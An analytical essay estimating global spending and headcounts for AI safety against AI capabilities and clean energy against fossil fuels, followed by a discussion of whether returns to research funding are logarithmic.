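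### Clean and fossil energy

The IEA expects the world to invest $3.4 trillion in energy in 2026, with about $2.2 trillion going to clean energy and $1.2 trillion to oil, gas and coal. That is roughly $1.80 for clean energy for every dollar invested in fossil fuels.

Fossil fuels still attracted more money than clean energy in 2015, but clean energy overtook them in 2016, according to McCarthy's *Chart*, an article for the news site Canary Media. *Five Takeaways from IEA's Report on World Energy Investment*, by the American energy research group RMI, likewise puts the clean share at under half ten years ago and two thirds in 2025. The table's first row comes from McCarthy and the others from the IEA.

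| Year | Clean investment per dollar of fossil investment |
|---|---|
| 2015 | Under $1 |
| 2018 | About $1 |
| 2023 | $1.80 |
| 2025 | $2.00 |
| 2026, expected | $1.80 |

Nearly all of the improvement came between 2018 and 2023. The apparent fall since 2025 may be due entirely to rounding, because totals that round to $2.2 trillion and $1.2 trillion could have any ratio from about 1.7 to 2.0.

Within electricity generation, however, the ratio seems to have fallen since 2024. The IEA's *The world now invests almost twice as much in clean energy* gave a ratio of clean to fossil power investment of about 2:1 in 2015 and projected 10:1 for 2024. For 2026, the IEA expects about $745 billion for renewables and nuclear, and its totals imply roughly $200 billion for fossil power stations, a ratio of about 4:1. Revised data could explain part of the drop. But gas-fired plants alone account for nearly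 $120 billion, so the 2026 ratio can't be much above 6:1.

AI is one of the reasons for new fossil investment. Developers approved more new gas-fired capacity in 2025 than in any year for 25 years, and American data centres were a major source of the demand. But technology companies also buy a lot of clean power, so they push the ratio of clean to fossil investment in both directions.

### What counts as clean?

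The IEA's figures for 2026 break down roughly as follows. The electrification row is the IEA's $2 trillion total for electricity supply and end uses minus its $1.6 trillion total for supply alone.

| Clean investment, 2026, expected | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Renewable power | 665 |
| Electricity grids | 550 |
| Electrification of vehicles, heating and industry | 400 |
| Efficiency | 350 |
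| Batteries for the power sector | 100 |
| Nuclear power | 80 |
| Low-emissions fuels | 30 |
| **Total** | **About 2,200** |

Grids are the most doubtful entry, since a power line also carries electricity from coal plants. Without them, the ratio falls from 1.8 to 1.4. If nuclear power and efficiency are also removed, it is almost exactly 1. Nuclear power emits very little, so there is no good climate reason to leave it out. Efficiency is less clear, because a gas boiler can qualify if it burns less gas than average.

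The fossil side has a larger omission. The IEA counts energy supply on both sides, but it counts things that use energy only if they are clean. It therefore includes the $6,000 premium on an electric car as clean investment but leaves out a $34,000 petrol car entirely. If drivers bought 60 million petrol and diesel cars in a year at $25,000 each, they would spend $1.5 trillion, more than all the fossil investment in the IEA's total. So the familiar two-to-one ratio overstates clean energy's lead.

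Falling solar prices, however, mean that the dollar ratio of clean to fossil investment understates how far construction has shifted toward clean energy. Adding a gigawatt of solar capacity cost about $3 billion in 2015 and $0.7 billion in 2025, so a dollar now buys over four times as much capacity.

### What do AI developers spend?

The largest figures are for capital spending, mostly on data centres and chips. In *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) adds up the 2026 plans of five companies to a total of as much as $828 billion: $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft, up to $145 billion for Meta and up to $88 billion for SpaceX, which includes the AI developer xAI. Several banks expect AI-related capital spending to reach $1 trillion in 2027.

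The companies have already spent most of the money forecast for the year. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the four largest had spent over $515 billion by the end of September, out of a planned $720–740 billion. They spent $210 billion in the third quarter, which was 84% more than a year earlier and 84% of their spending in all of 2024.

The five-company total is an imperfect measure of AI investment because it includes Amazon's warehouses and SpaceX's rockets, and leaves out Chinese companies and many smaller owners of data centres. A better figure for 2025 is the IEA's estimate that the world invested $565 billion in data centres, including $105 billion for their energy supply. That total was more than the world invested in oil supply.

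Most of this equipment serves customers, though, and using it to answer questions about tax returns, for example, doesn't make AI more powerful. Research budgets are a closer measure of spending on AI development, but they are harder to find.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, and its reported results give a rough starting point. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11%. Research and serving customers therefore cost about $15 billion in total. If half of that was research, the company spent $7.5 billion on it in the quarter. Revenue had grown by 45% in three months, so research spending was presumably lower earlier in the year, and $20 billion for 2026 is a reasonable guess. Five developers on that scale (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta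 and xAI) would spend $100 billion.

The technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025, or about $13 billion at an annual rate. If the other leading developers together spent twice as much, the total was about $40 billion. Either total could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

### How much do companies spend on safety?

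US-listed companies must report their research and development spending, but they don't have to say how much of it was for safety.

A company's stated purpose doesn't establish how much of its spending counts as safety spending. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's public benefit purpose as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. On a generous reading, all of its spending is therefore safety spending. A critic would count most of it as development spending, because the company builds some of the most powerful models in the world. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A prospectus is meant to sell shares, so its tone is only weak evidence about the budget.

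OpenAI made the best-known pledge of computing power for AI safety in July 2023, when it promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team working on the alignment of very capable systems. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never received close to that amount, and OpenAI disbanded it that month. Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the team's share would soon have become small, because the pledge didn't grow with the company's computing power. If a company's computing power grows tenfold, 20% of the old amount is 2% of the new.

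The share appears similar when measured by staff. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that the company's staff working on the safety of human-level AI had fallen from around 30 to about 16. OpenAI employed well over a thousand people, so the 16 were under 2% of its staff. His count probably leaves out people who worked on misuse or on making products behave well.

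If companies spend between 1% and 5% of their research budgets on safety, they spent $0.4–2 billion in 2025 and will spend $1–5 billion in 2026. These figures are nearly all guesswork, because the budgets are extrapolations from single companies and the evidence for the share is two years old and mostly about OpenAI. The lower half of the range is more plausible for work aimed at severe harm, since $5 billion would pay for 5,000 people at $1 million each, including computing. A total near the top would probably have to include a lot of work that companies do mainly because customers want reliable products.

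#### Safety's share of research papers

The share of AI publications that are about safety is a second measure, and it doesn't depend on company accounts. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), by Bengio, Hinton, Yao and colleagues, puts this share at 1–3%. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory found about 2% for 2017 to 2022.

These shares agree well with the guess about budgets, but they are shares of papers, not of spending. A paper on a new training method counts the same as a paper on its dangers, even if the first required $50 million of computing and the second only a laptop.

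Companies also choose what to publish. Suppose a developer has 90 capabilities projects and 10 safety projects, and publishes all of its safety results but only a tenth of its capabilities results, to keep its methods from competitors. Safety would then be 10% of its research but over half of its papers. Both problems make safety's share of publications higher than its share of spending, at least among the leading developers. The published figures are also too old to reflect the recent growth in funding.

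### Total spending on AI safety

The table adds the company estimate to the earlier ranges for philanthropy and for government institutes.

| Billions of dollars | 2025 | 2026, expected |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | 0.5–0.55 | 1.4–2.3 |
| Governments | 0.1–0.3 | 0.1–0.3 |
| Companies | 0.4–2.0 | 1.0–5.0 |
| **Total** | **1.0–2.9** | **2.5–7.6** |

Most of the uncertainty comes from the company row. Some spending is probably counted twice, because companies sometimes pay for outside research that a funder's or an institute's total could also include, but the amount is too small to matter beside a fivefold range.

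The $1 billion in Todd's chart is at the bottom of the range for 2025, though the range covers more kinds of work than his figure did.

Total AI safety spending is also fairer to compare with climate finance, which includes companies' spending. CPI's preliminary climate finance total for 2025 was about 4,100 times AI safety philanthropy but only 700 to 2,100 times total AI safety spending. Counting companies' own safety work could therefore shrink the apparent gap by half or more.

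Within AI, the gap is in the other direction from energy.

| | Protective spending | Spending on the other side | Other side per protective dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, 2026 | $2.2 trillion | $1.2 trillion, fossil investment | $0.55 |
| AI, 2026, against research | $2.5–7.6 billion | $95–99 billion, research other than safety | $12–40 |
| AI, 2026, against capital spending | $2.5–7.6 billion | $828 billion, five companies | $110–330 |

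Even if the research estimate is double the true figure, capabilities research still gets at least six times as much money as safety research. No reasonable correction would bring the AI ratio close to the ratio of clean to fossil investment.

### Does the analogy hold?

Clean energy substitutes for fossil energy. When a solar farm supplies a factory, a coal plant can burn less coal, and enough solar farms could force the plant to close. Safety research doesn't replace capabilities research in this way. A developer that hires ten more alignment researchers will normally keep building the same models.

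Clean energy doesn't automatically replace fossil fuels either. McCarthy points out that renewables have grown at record rates while emissions kept rising, because countries used more electricity. The Energy Transitions Commission (2026), a group that studies how to decarbonise the economy, reports that clean investment reached a record in 2025 while emissions were only levelling off. Investment adds new equipment, but emissions come from all the equipment in use, most of which is old. The world could therefore invest twice as much in clean energy as in fossil fuels for years without emissions falling much.

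Not all fossil investment expands the industry. According to the IEA's *World Energy Investment 2025*, about 40% of that year's spending on oil and gas fields was for slowing the decline of existing ones.

Carbon capture is a closer equivalent to AI safety, because it makes a fossil fuel plant less harmful while the plant keeps running. The IEA puts investment in carbon capture at a little over $5 billion in 2025, when fossil fuel investment was about $1.1 trillion, or around $220 for every dollar invested in carbon capture. The ratio for AI looked similar that year, with $200–570 invested in data centres for every dollar spent on AI safety.

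The AI equivalent of a solar farm would be a safer kind of system that did the same jobs and took customers from the dangerous kind. LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded in 2025 with about $30 million in donations, is trying to build AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. If that works, it could compete with risky systems. But solar power grew largely because it became cheap and because countries wanted to import less fuel. According to the IEA, net importers of fossil fuels accounted for about 70% of the growth in clean spending over the five years to 2025. Buyers of AI don't yet have a comparable reason to prefer a system that can do less.

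#### Overlap between safety and capabilities

The boundary between the two sides is also less clear in AI. Research on getting models to follow instructions, a standard example, could reasonably count as either safety or development. OpenAI researchers reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a model trained on human feedback to those of a model over 100 times larger that had not been trained to follow instructions. The method came partly from alignment research, but it also made chatbots far more useful, which attracted customers and money for larger models.

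Capabilities research can help safety too. A more capable model may be better at finding security holes before attackers do, or at checking another model's reasoning. Mowshowitz describes AI that improves AI as the core of Anthropic's business plan. Such AI could speed up alignment research along with everything else, though people disagree about whether alignment would keep up.

These overlaps make the ratio less certain but don't reverse it. If 10% of the $95 billion of capabilities research in 2026 really improves safety, moving that amount to the top estimate of safety spending gives about $17 billion for safety and $86 billion for capabilities. The ratio is still about 5 to 1, and this ignores any safety work that speeds development.

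#### Money that serves customers

The comparison with capital spending is weaker still. If a tenth of the $828 billion were for developing new models, the relevant amount would be $83 billion, close to the estimate for research. The rest still matters, because income from customers pays for the next model and widespread use creates its own risks. But it would be a mistake to count a hospital's use of a data centre as spending against safety.

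Capital spending can also fall for reasons unrelated to risk. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that four of the five companies spent more on investment in the third quarter of 2026 than their operations brought in, and share prices fell partly in response. If investors forced the companies to halve their planned spending, the ratio would double in safety's favour without anyone doing more safety research. Whether the world would be safer would depend on which projects the companies cut.

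Another reason not to look for a correct ratio in AI is that safety spending may not need to grow in step with capabilities spending. A solar farm supplies only the customers on its grid, so replacing twice as much coal takes roughly twice as many farms. But a good method for detecting deception in a model could work on thousands of models once someone has found it. Some safety work, such as monitoring what AI agents do, does have to grow with capabilities spending, and every new type of model may need new tests.

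### The one-third proposal

Bengio and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research and development budgets into safety and ethical use. Their research agenda includes making systems honest and open to oversight, understanding how they work internally, and testing them for dangerous abilities.

If developers spend $100 billion on research in 2026, a third of that would be $33 billion, or 7 to 33 times what they are estimated to spend on safety now. Capabilities would still get $2 for each dollar spent on safety, roughly the reverse of energy investment, where clean energy gets about $2 for each dollar that goes to fossil fuels.

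If a rule sets safety spending as a share of a company's budget, that spending rises with the budget, so it can't fall further behind simply because the company grows. Outsiders can also discuss a share more easily than a list of research projects. And nobody has to know in advance which projects will work, which helps because researchers disagree so much.

One objection is that a third is a round number that nobody derived from an estimate of how much good the extra money would do. The right share might be 10% or 60%. It could be higher for a company training the most capable models than for one that makes translation software, but the proposal sets the same target for both. The objection is not very strong while the actual share seems to be below 10%, since most plausible targets would require a large increase.

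Relabelling is a more serious problem. A company could count its work on instruction-following, spam filters and customer privacy as safety, and reach a third of its research budget without reducing the chance of a catastrophe. The phrase "ethical use" would allow much of this. The company could also shrink that budget on paper by classing its largest training runs as production costs. Auditors already check research budgets, but they would need a definition of safety that companies couldn't easily stretch. Such a definition is hard to write because safety and capabilities overlap.

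Another difficulty is that if one developer moves $7 billion from capabilities to safety and its rivals don't, it may lose customers to them. As Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's position, the company will not slow development alone and wants rules for the whole industry. A legal requirement would spread the cost more evenly, at least within the countries that adopted it.

The last objection is that spending is an input. A company could spend a third of its budget on safety and still release a model that had failed its tests, while another could spend 5% and hold the model back. People who raise this objection would rather have governments set conditions for training or releasing a model and let companies find the cheapest way to meet them. That approach has worked reasonably well for pollution, where regulators usually limit a factory's emissions rather than dictate the share of its budget it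 spends on filters. But it requires measuring the danger, and many of the tests for AI don't exist yet. In the meantime, a spending rule would at least pay people to develop them.

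## How many people work on climate change and on AI safety?

Headcounts are a partial check on the spending figures, because counting staff doesn't require deciding whether to count a loan or a multi-year grant in full. They also matter to people choosing a career rather than a charity. 80,000 Hours estimates that around 1,000 people research AI alignment and control, compared with the millions who work on climate change or global health. Most of those millions are not researchers, though. Climate change has perhaps 8 times as many research authors as AI safety, but over 5,000 times as many workers of all kinds.

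### How many people work on AI safety?

80,000 Hours takes its figure from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025), which estimated that the field had about 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in September 2025. Two people who each spend half their time on AI safety count as one FTE. About 600 were in technical research and 500 in governance, policy and advocacy. The 80,000 Hours description is therefore a little too generous, since on a strict reading only the 600 technical FTEs could be researching alignment and control.

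McAleese listed 67 active technical organisations and 49 non-technical ones. For each, he looked at its staff page, LinkedIn and published work, and made what he calls "an intuitive guess" at its number of full-time equivalents (FTEs). At AI companies he tried to count only teams that work on safety full-time, and he estimated 40 technical FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI.

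Guesses like these can be too low or too high. McAleese estimated that the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley had 10 technical FTEs, but one of its researchers put the number at about 18. He estimated that the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge had 25 non-technical FTEs, but a researcher there thought only about a quarter of its work was relevant.

Undercounting is probably the bigger problem, because the method misses academics who study AI safety without calling it that. One commenter noticed that McAleese keeps raising his estimates for past years, apparently because he finds more people who were already in the field. The commenter inferred that the true number of technical researchers could be 50–100% higher than the current count of 600, or about 900 to 1,200. *Loss of control*, an 80,000 Hours profile updated in 2026, also calls 1,100 a likely undercount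 and estimates that "a few thousand" people work on major AI risks.

Spending on AI safety also suggests that McAleese missed a good many people. Philanthropists and the British and American institutes together provided about $657 million for AI safety in 2025. At the $350,000 per person that IFP allowed for CAISI's staff, this would pay for about 1,900 people. McAleese counted about 990, excluding the big AI companies. The estimate of 1,900 is too high because some of the money buys computing and some of the grants cover later years, but this probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

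The mismatch is larger for the companies. McAleese counted about 110 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, including governance staff. They would cost $110 million a year at $1 million each, including computing, but the earlier estimate of company safety spending in 2025 was $0.4–2 billion. Either these companies employ several times as many safety staff as McAleese counted, or the spending estimate is too high. Both are plausible because both numbers rely heavily on guesswork.

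#### How fast is the field growing?

McAleese had made a similar count in 2022, so there are two ways to work out a growth rate.

| | 2022 | 2025 | Annual growth between the two counts | Annual growth in McAleese's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical FTEs | 300 | 604 | 26% | 21% |
| Non-technical FTEs | 100 | 500 | 71% | About 30% |

The model's growth rates are probably too low. It assumes that every organisation has always been its present size, so it counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year the company was founded. This overstates the early numbers and so understates growth. The growth rates calculated by comparing the two counts are probably too high, because McAleese included more organisations the second time. But much of the growth in governance work is real. The number of researchers who list AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar rose from 45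 in 2022 to over 300 in 2025.

*How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, 2023), written for 80,000 Hours, estimates the number at 400 FTEs, the same total as McAleese's for 2022.

If the AI safety field has kept growing at the model's rates, it had about 1,450 FTEs by December 2026, roughly a third more than in September 2025. Its philanthropic funding is on course to triple between 2025 and 2026. The two measures agreed reasonably well in 2025, but funding is now growing much faster than headcount, so AI safety would still look much more neglected judged by headcount alone than by its budget.

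The research workforce building advanced AI is also small. 80,000 Hours thinks fewer than 10,000 people do research on frontier AI, which is at most 17 for each technical safety FTE in McAleese's estimate. This ratio is close to the low end of the estimate for spending in 2026, which is that developers spend $12–40 on other research for each dollar spent on AI safety.

#### Who counts as working on alignment?

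A narrower definition of AI safety work gives a much smaller number. In June 2026 *PSA*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. It listed the Alignment Research Center, parts of Google DeepMind, probably a new organisation called Sequent, and some scattered individuals. It said most other people in AI safety work on things like evaluations, control and policy, which help only indirectly. The post wasn't a complaint, and neither of its two authors works on alignment.

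One commenter replied that "a few hundred people" do direct alignment work. He counted research on supervising today's models, understanding how they generalise and studying their internal workings, because he expected much of it to remain useful as models improve. Other commenters thought we would learn little about superintelligent systems from methods that work on weak ones.

The disagreement is about which research will turn out to help, so better staff lists won't settle it. Someone who agrees with the post should think alignment is extremely neglected, but should also rate most of what AI safety funders now support as low in tractability.

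### Counting papers instead

Publications can help find researchers who don't work at an AI safety organisation. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences by their titles and abstracts. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. The conferences also nearly tripled in size, so the number of safety papers rose from about 35 to about 1,290.

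That is a 37-fold increase in five years, while 21% annual growth would have multiplied technical staff by only 2.6. Some of the difference must come from academics whom McAleese didn't count, and some probably comes from authors who have started describing the same kind of work as safety. The 6.4% is well above the 1–3% share that older studies found, though those covered different sets of publications.

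Silva criticizes the definition behind these numbers, which counts preventing misalignment, misuse and catastrophe as safety, but discrimination and privacy as AI ethics. Silva argues that this division treats harm to Black people as a lesser problem, and found that none of the 2,182 safety papers named Black or African-diaspora communities. Anyone who accepts this argument would count many more people as working on safety and would see the field's purpose differently.

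*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) found 3.2 authors per paper in a set of AI safety and AI ethics papers. At that rate, about 4,100 people contributed to a safety paper at one of the ten conferences in 2025. But only 22% of the authors in that study had written more than one paper. If the same is true of the conference papers, about 900 of the 4,100 are regular contributors, which is not far from McAleese's count of technical staff.

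### How many people research climate change?

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, chose 721 experts to write and edit its sixth assessment, which they did part-time and unpaid. The total number of climate researchers is much larger, because the IPCC picks a small group to summarise everybody else's work. This group alone is larger than McAleese's entire count of technical AI safety researchers.

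Counting papers again gives a better estimate. Lynas, Houlton and Perry searched a large database of journals and found 88,125 English-language papers about climate change or global warming published from 2012 to late 2020, or about 9,900 a year. If each paper had 3.2 authors, as in AI, about 32,000 people a year would have written one. Many of them were presumably ecologists or economists who spend most of their time on other subjects.

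The search would have missed a lot of research on clean technology, since a paper on battery chemistry needn't mention the climate. Including this work could easily triple the number. 80,000 Hours estimates that the world has about 10 million scientists, so if 1% of them work on climate science or low-emissions energy, there are 100,000 such researchers. The 1% is a guess, but it is compatible with the $47 billion that governments spend on such research. That would pay for about 135,000 people at $350,000 each, or fewer because some of the money goes to equipment and demonstration plants.

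The wider climate workforce is far larger. The International Renewable Energy Agency counted about 16 million jobs in renewable energy in 2023, including jobs installing solar panels and growing crops for biofuels. The total would be higher if it included people who insulate houses or build electric cars.

### The ratio depends on who counts

| | Climate | AI safety | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors of papers in a year | 32,000 (2012–20 average) | 4,100 (2025) | 8 |
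| Researchers, including clean technology | 100,000 (rough guess) | 600–1,200 FTEs (2025) | 80–170 |
| Wider workforce | 16 million (2023) | 3,000 (2026, "a few thousand") | 5,300 |

The ratio in the first row is probably too low, because climate research has grown since 2020. On the other hand, the AI figure covers only ten conferences. The second row allows for McAleese having missed half of the technical researchers.

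Mixing the rows can give a misleading ratio. Dividing 32,000 climate authors by 600 AI safety FTEs gives 53, but that compares everyone who wrote even one climate paper with people who work on AI safety full-time.

The last row has the same problem as the $2 trillion of climate finance. Most people who install solar panels are doing an ordinary job for a customer who wants cheaper electricity, and AI safety has no equivalent of them. Charities are a closer match. 80,000 Hours points out that the Nature Conservancy, an American environmental charity, has 3,000–4,000 employees, about as many as work on major AI risks altogether. (Much of what the Conservancy does is protect land and wildlife, so one shouldn't count all of its staff as working on climate change.)

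For someone choosing a career, the relevant number is how many people already do the job they would do. For a chemist deciding between battery research and AI safety, that number is in the second row. The table is probably not relevant to an electrician, since the world needs many people to wire up solar panels, and the 10,000th can be about as useful as the 100th.

If returns to labour are logarithmic and everything else is equal, an extra AI safety researcher does about 8 times as much good as an extra climate researcher using the first row's figures, and 80 to 170 times as much using the second row's. Only the second range reaches 80,000 Hours' hundredfold threshold, and that range depends on a guess about how many scientists work on clean technology.

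### What do headcounts miss?

A headcount gives a new graduate the same weight as a professor who runs a laboratory. This matters more for AI safety, which is young and is training people very quickly. Its research fellowships were expected to produce 2,000–2,500 graduates in 2026, more people than McAleese found in the whole field. If most of them got jobs, the headcount would more than double, but the field would have hardly any more people able to lead a research programme. (Nor would it have many more grantmakers or founders, who are also scarce.)

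A larger problem is that AI systems now do some of the research. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents had completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

Suppose a researcher's work consists of three-hour tasks. She gives each one to an agent, spends half an hour checking the result, and does the task herself if the agent failed.

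- With no agent, each task takes her 3 hours.
- If the agent succeeds 23% of the time, each task takes her an average of 2.8 hours, so she gets 7% more done.
- If it succeeds 46% of the time, each task takes her 2.1 hours, so she gets 42% more done.

Doubling the success rate makes the gain six times as large because the time she spends checking stays the same. This example overstates the effect, since real research also includes longer tasks and people presumably give agents work they expect the agents to manage. But it shows how output per person can start to rise quickly after a period in which agents made little difference.

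The agents are also expensive. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or over $500,000 in a working year. That is more than the $350,000 IFP allows for a member of staff. Where researchers work like this, counting people leaves out more than half the cost of the research, so budgets are the better measure.

AI labour could in principle far exceed human labour. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate by Epoch AI that OpenAI had enough computing power in 2025 to run about 7 million "AI workers" with the abilities of GPT-5, its main model that year. Assigning 1% of them to safety would have provided 70,000, over 60 times McAleese's count. They would have achieved less than 70,000 human researchers, because an agent that often fails at a three-hour task can't run a year-long project.

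AI agents will probably raise output per person more in AI safety than in climate research. Most technical AI safety work consists of writing code and running experiments on computers, which is what agents do best. They can help a climate scientist write a model, but a crop trial still takes a growing season. Agents also speed up capabilities research, and the companies that build them can use them at cost, while a nonprofit has to pay for access. So AI safety researchers could each get much more done and still fall further behind the systems they are trying to make safe.

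## Does each extra dollar do less good as a field grows?

Inferring a difference in good done from a gap in spending or staff requires an assumption about returns, here that they are logarithmic. If they are, the next dollar does ten times as much good in a field with a tenth of the resources. If returns diminish more slowly, the same gap makes much less difference. If returns increase, the richer field could be the better place to give.

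The case for logarithmic returns comes mainly from a series of posts written around 2014 by Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. His argument is fairly good for research but hardly applies to building solar farms.

### Where the logarithm comes from

Cotton-Barratt starts with a single problem of unknown difficulty, such as building an economical fusion reactor or precisely describing human values. He assumes that spending achieves nothing until it reaches some threshold, and then solves the problem completely.

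Someone who doesn't know even the order of magnitude of the threshold should think it about as likely to be between $10 million and $100 million as between $100 million and $1 billion. If the plausible range runs from x to y, the chance of success by the time spending reaches z is

chance of success = log(z/x) ÷ log(y/x)

Suppose the range is $10 million to $10 billion, or about ten doublings, so each doubling adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success. The first doubling costs $10 million and the last costs about $5 billion, so the chance that any particular dollar solves the problem is proportional to 1/z, where z is the amount already spent.

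That is how things look before work starts. Failure also teaches us something. After $1 billion without success, the threshold must be between $1 billion and $10 billion, so the next doubling has a 30% chance rather than 10%. The next dollar is then about 33 times less likely to succeed than the first one was, instead of 100 times. (This assumes that the problem is solvable at all, and long failure is also some evidence that it isn't.)

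Cotton-Barratt argues that the same pattern should appear in fields that contain many problems, as most do. He calls this the law of logarithmic returns. He assumes that the problems are one-off and fairly different from each other, that their difficulties are spread over several orders of magnitude, that harder problems aren't systematically more or less valuable, and that no single discovery dwarfs the rest.

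Imagine a field with ten problems at each of four levels of difficulty. Solving any problem does one unit of good, and researchers take the easiest first.

| Cost of each problem | Cost of all ten | Total spent so far | Total good done |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $10 million | $10 million | 10 |
| $10 million | $100 million | $110 million | 20 |
| $100 million | $1 billion | $1.11 billion | 30 |
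| $1 billion | $10 billion | $11.11 billion | 40 |

Each roughly tenfold increase in total spending buys the same ten units of good. If R is the total spent, and a and b are constants, then

good done = a × log(R) + b

good done by the next dollar = a ÷ R

The second line is the slope of the first.

Researchers don't know exactly how hard each problem is, so Cotton-Barratt also considers two extreme cases. Returns are still roughly logarithmic if researchers know everything and start with the problems that offer the most benefit for their cost, but they fall a little more slowly if researchers know nothing and work on every problem at once. In one of his spreadsheets for the second case, which had 100 problems, each 5% harder than the one before, doubling the resources from 1,000 to 2,000 units cut the marginal return by a factor of 1.4, instead of the 2 that logarithmic returns would give.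 With 200 problems, the factor was 1.9. He suspects the slower fall is mostly an artefact, because his model runs out of problems, while real fields tend to find new ones.

The assumption that problems are one-off matters more for climate change. A reliable way to detect deception in a model only has to be found once, but solar panels have to be installed on each roof. Cotton-Barratt sets aside repeated tasks, such as giving a laptop to every child, because people can estimate their cost fairly well. His argument therefore gives no reason to expect logarithmic returns on $2 trillion of climate finance, most of which pays for repeated tasks.

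### Does the evidence fit?

If a field's resources grow exponentially and its returns are logarithmic, its progress should be steady. A field that grows by 7% a year doubles in about a decade, so it should achieve about as much in each decade as in the last.

Cotton-Barratt gives two examples from research. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued in 1978 that the number of first-rate scientific discoveries rose linearly with time while the resources for science rose exponentially. Cotton-Barratt found this work after deriving the law, so it tests the law slightly better than an example he started from would. The cumulative number of new drugs approved in the United States has also risen roughly linearly, while resources have grown exponentially.

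Both examples depend on what one counts. Somebody has to decide which discoveries are first-rate, and a cure for a disease and a slight improvement on an existing drug each count as one approval. Cotton-Barratt also says it is unclear whether the drug pattern is entirely due to researchers using up the easy discoveries.

The choice of unit can turn diminishing returns into increasing ones. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. If the number of researchers also grows exponentially, returns look logarithmic when we count doublings, but they could easily be increasing when we count transistors. For AI safety, we want to measure the reduction in the chance of a catastrophe, but nobody has a series of such measurements.

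Cotton-Barratt expects the law to break down at the beginning and end of a field. He cites a paper by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the total number of contributors. The number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total in mature fields, but with its square root in young ones, so quadrupling the total in a young field doubled the number of first-rate contributors. Cotton-Barratt notes that this number may be a poor proxy for progress. But AI safety is a young field, so the square-root finding is some reason to think its returns diminish more slowly than logarithmically.

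If the value of the next dollar falls with the square root of funding, the rise in philanthropic funding for AI safety from $554 million in 2025 to an expected $1.8 billion in 2026 would reduce that value by a factor of only 1.8, instead of 3.2. But if climate work followed the same curve, AI safety would gain less from being the smaller field.

### Equal tractability is an assumption about the curve

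The three-factor formula doesn't mention logarithms, but people who use it usually assume them. Tractability is the share of the problem solved for each percentage increase in resources. A comment on Thomas Kwa's *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022) gives the algebra:

tractability = (good done by the next dollar × R) ÷ good done by solving the whole problem

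With logarithmic returns, the next dollar does a ÷ R units of good. Tractability multiplies this by R, so the R cancels and tractability is the same however much money the field has. With any other curve, tractability changes as the field grows. Someone who gives climate change and AI safety the same tractability score, and uses only neglectedness to adjust for their different funding, has therefore assumed logarithmic returns.

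Kwa also argues that tractability doesn't vary much between problems. Suppose that doubling the resources for a typical problem solves 10% of it. If a problem were ten times less tractable, a thousandfold increase in resources, which is ten doublings, would solve only 10% of it. Kwa thinks most solvable problems are easier than this. For example, he thinks a thousandfold increase would give humanity much better than a 10% chance of starting a colony on Mars. If a problem were ten times more tractable than usual, one doubling would solve it completely, and such opportunities are rare. So the tractability of most problems should fall within a hundredfold range.

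This supports the case for AI safety less than it might seem to. A hundredfold range is wide enough to offset every gap in philanthropic funding since 2024. Kwa also makes exceptions for problems that may be impossible to solve and problems that nobody knows how to approach. People who are pessimistic about alignment tend to think it belongs in one of these two groups.

The hundredfold rule is also easy to misuse, as Lizka Vaintrob shows in *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* (2025), a guide to errors in rough importance-tractability-neglectedness calculations. Suppose a plan to vaccinate 100 people looks as good as some other project. Someone then redefines the plan's goal to include another 100,000 people in a war zone, whom almost nobody is trying to reach. The problem is now about 1,000 times larger and still neglected. If tractability can fall by at most a factor of 100, the plan now looks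 at least ten times better, although the next dollar would still vaccinate the same people.

This mistake is easy to make with a broad goal such as "making sure that advanced AI goes well". Vaintrob doubts that any amount of technical alignment research could nearly eliminate the risk of rogue AI making the Earth uninhabitable. If that's right, we shouldn't credit alignment research with the value of removing the whole risk.

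### Curves that fall more slowly

A more general formula lets the rate of decline vary:

good done by the next dollar = k × R^(−η)

Economists call this form isoelastic. The constant k depends on the problem, and η (eta) measures how quickly returns diminish. If η is 0, every dollar does the same good. If it is 0.5, total good grows with the square root of spending, as in Wagner-Döbler's young fields. If it is 1, total good grows with the logarithm of spending.

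In 2021, Open Philanthropy used an η of 0.375 to model the funding opportunities of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that mostly recommends global health programmes. At that value, the next dollar does 23% less good after spending doubles, compared with 50% less under logarithmic returns.

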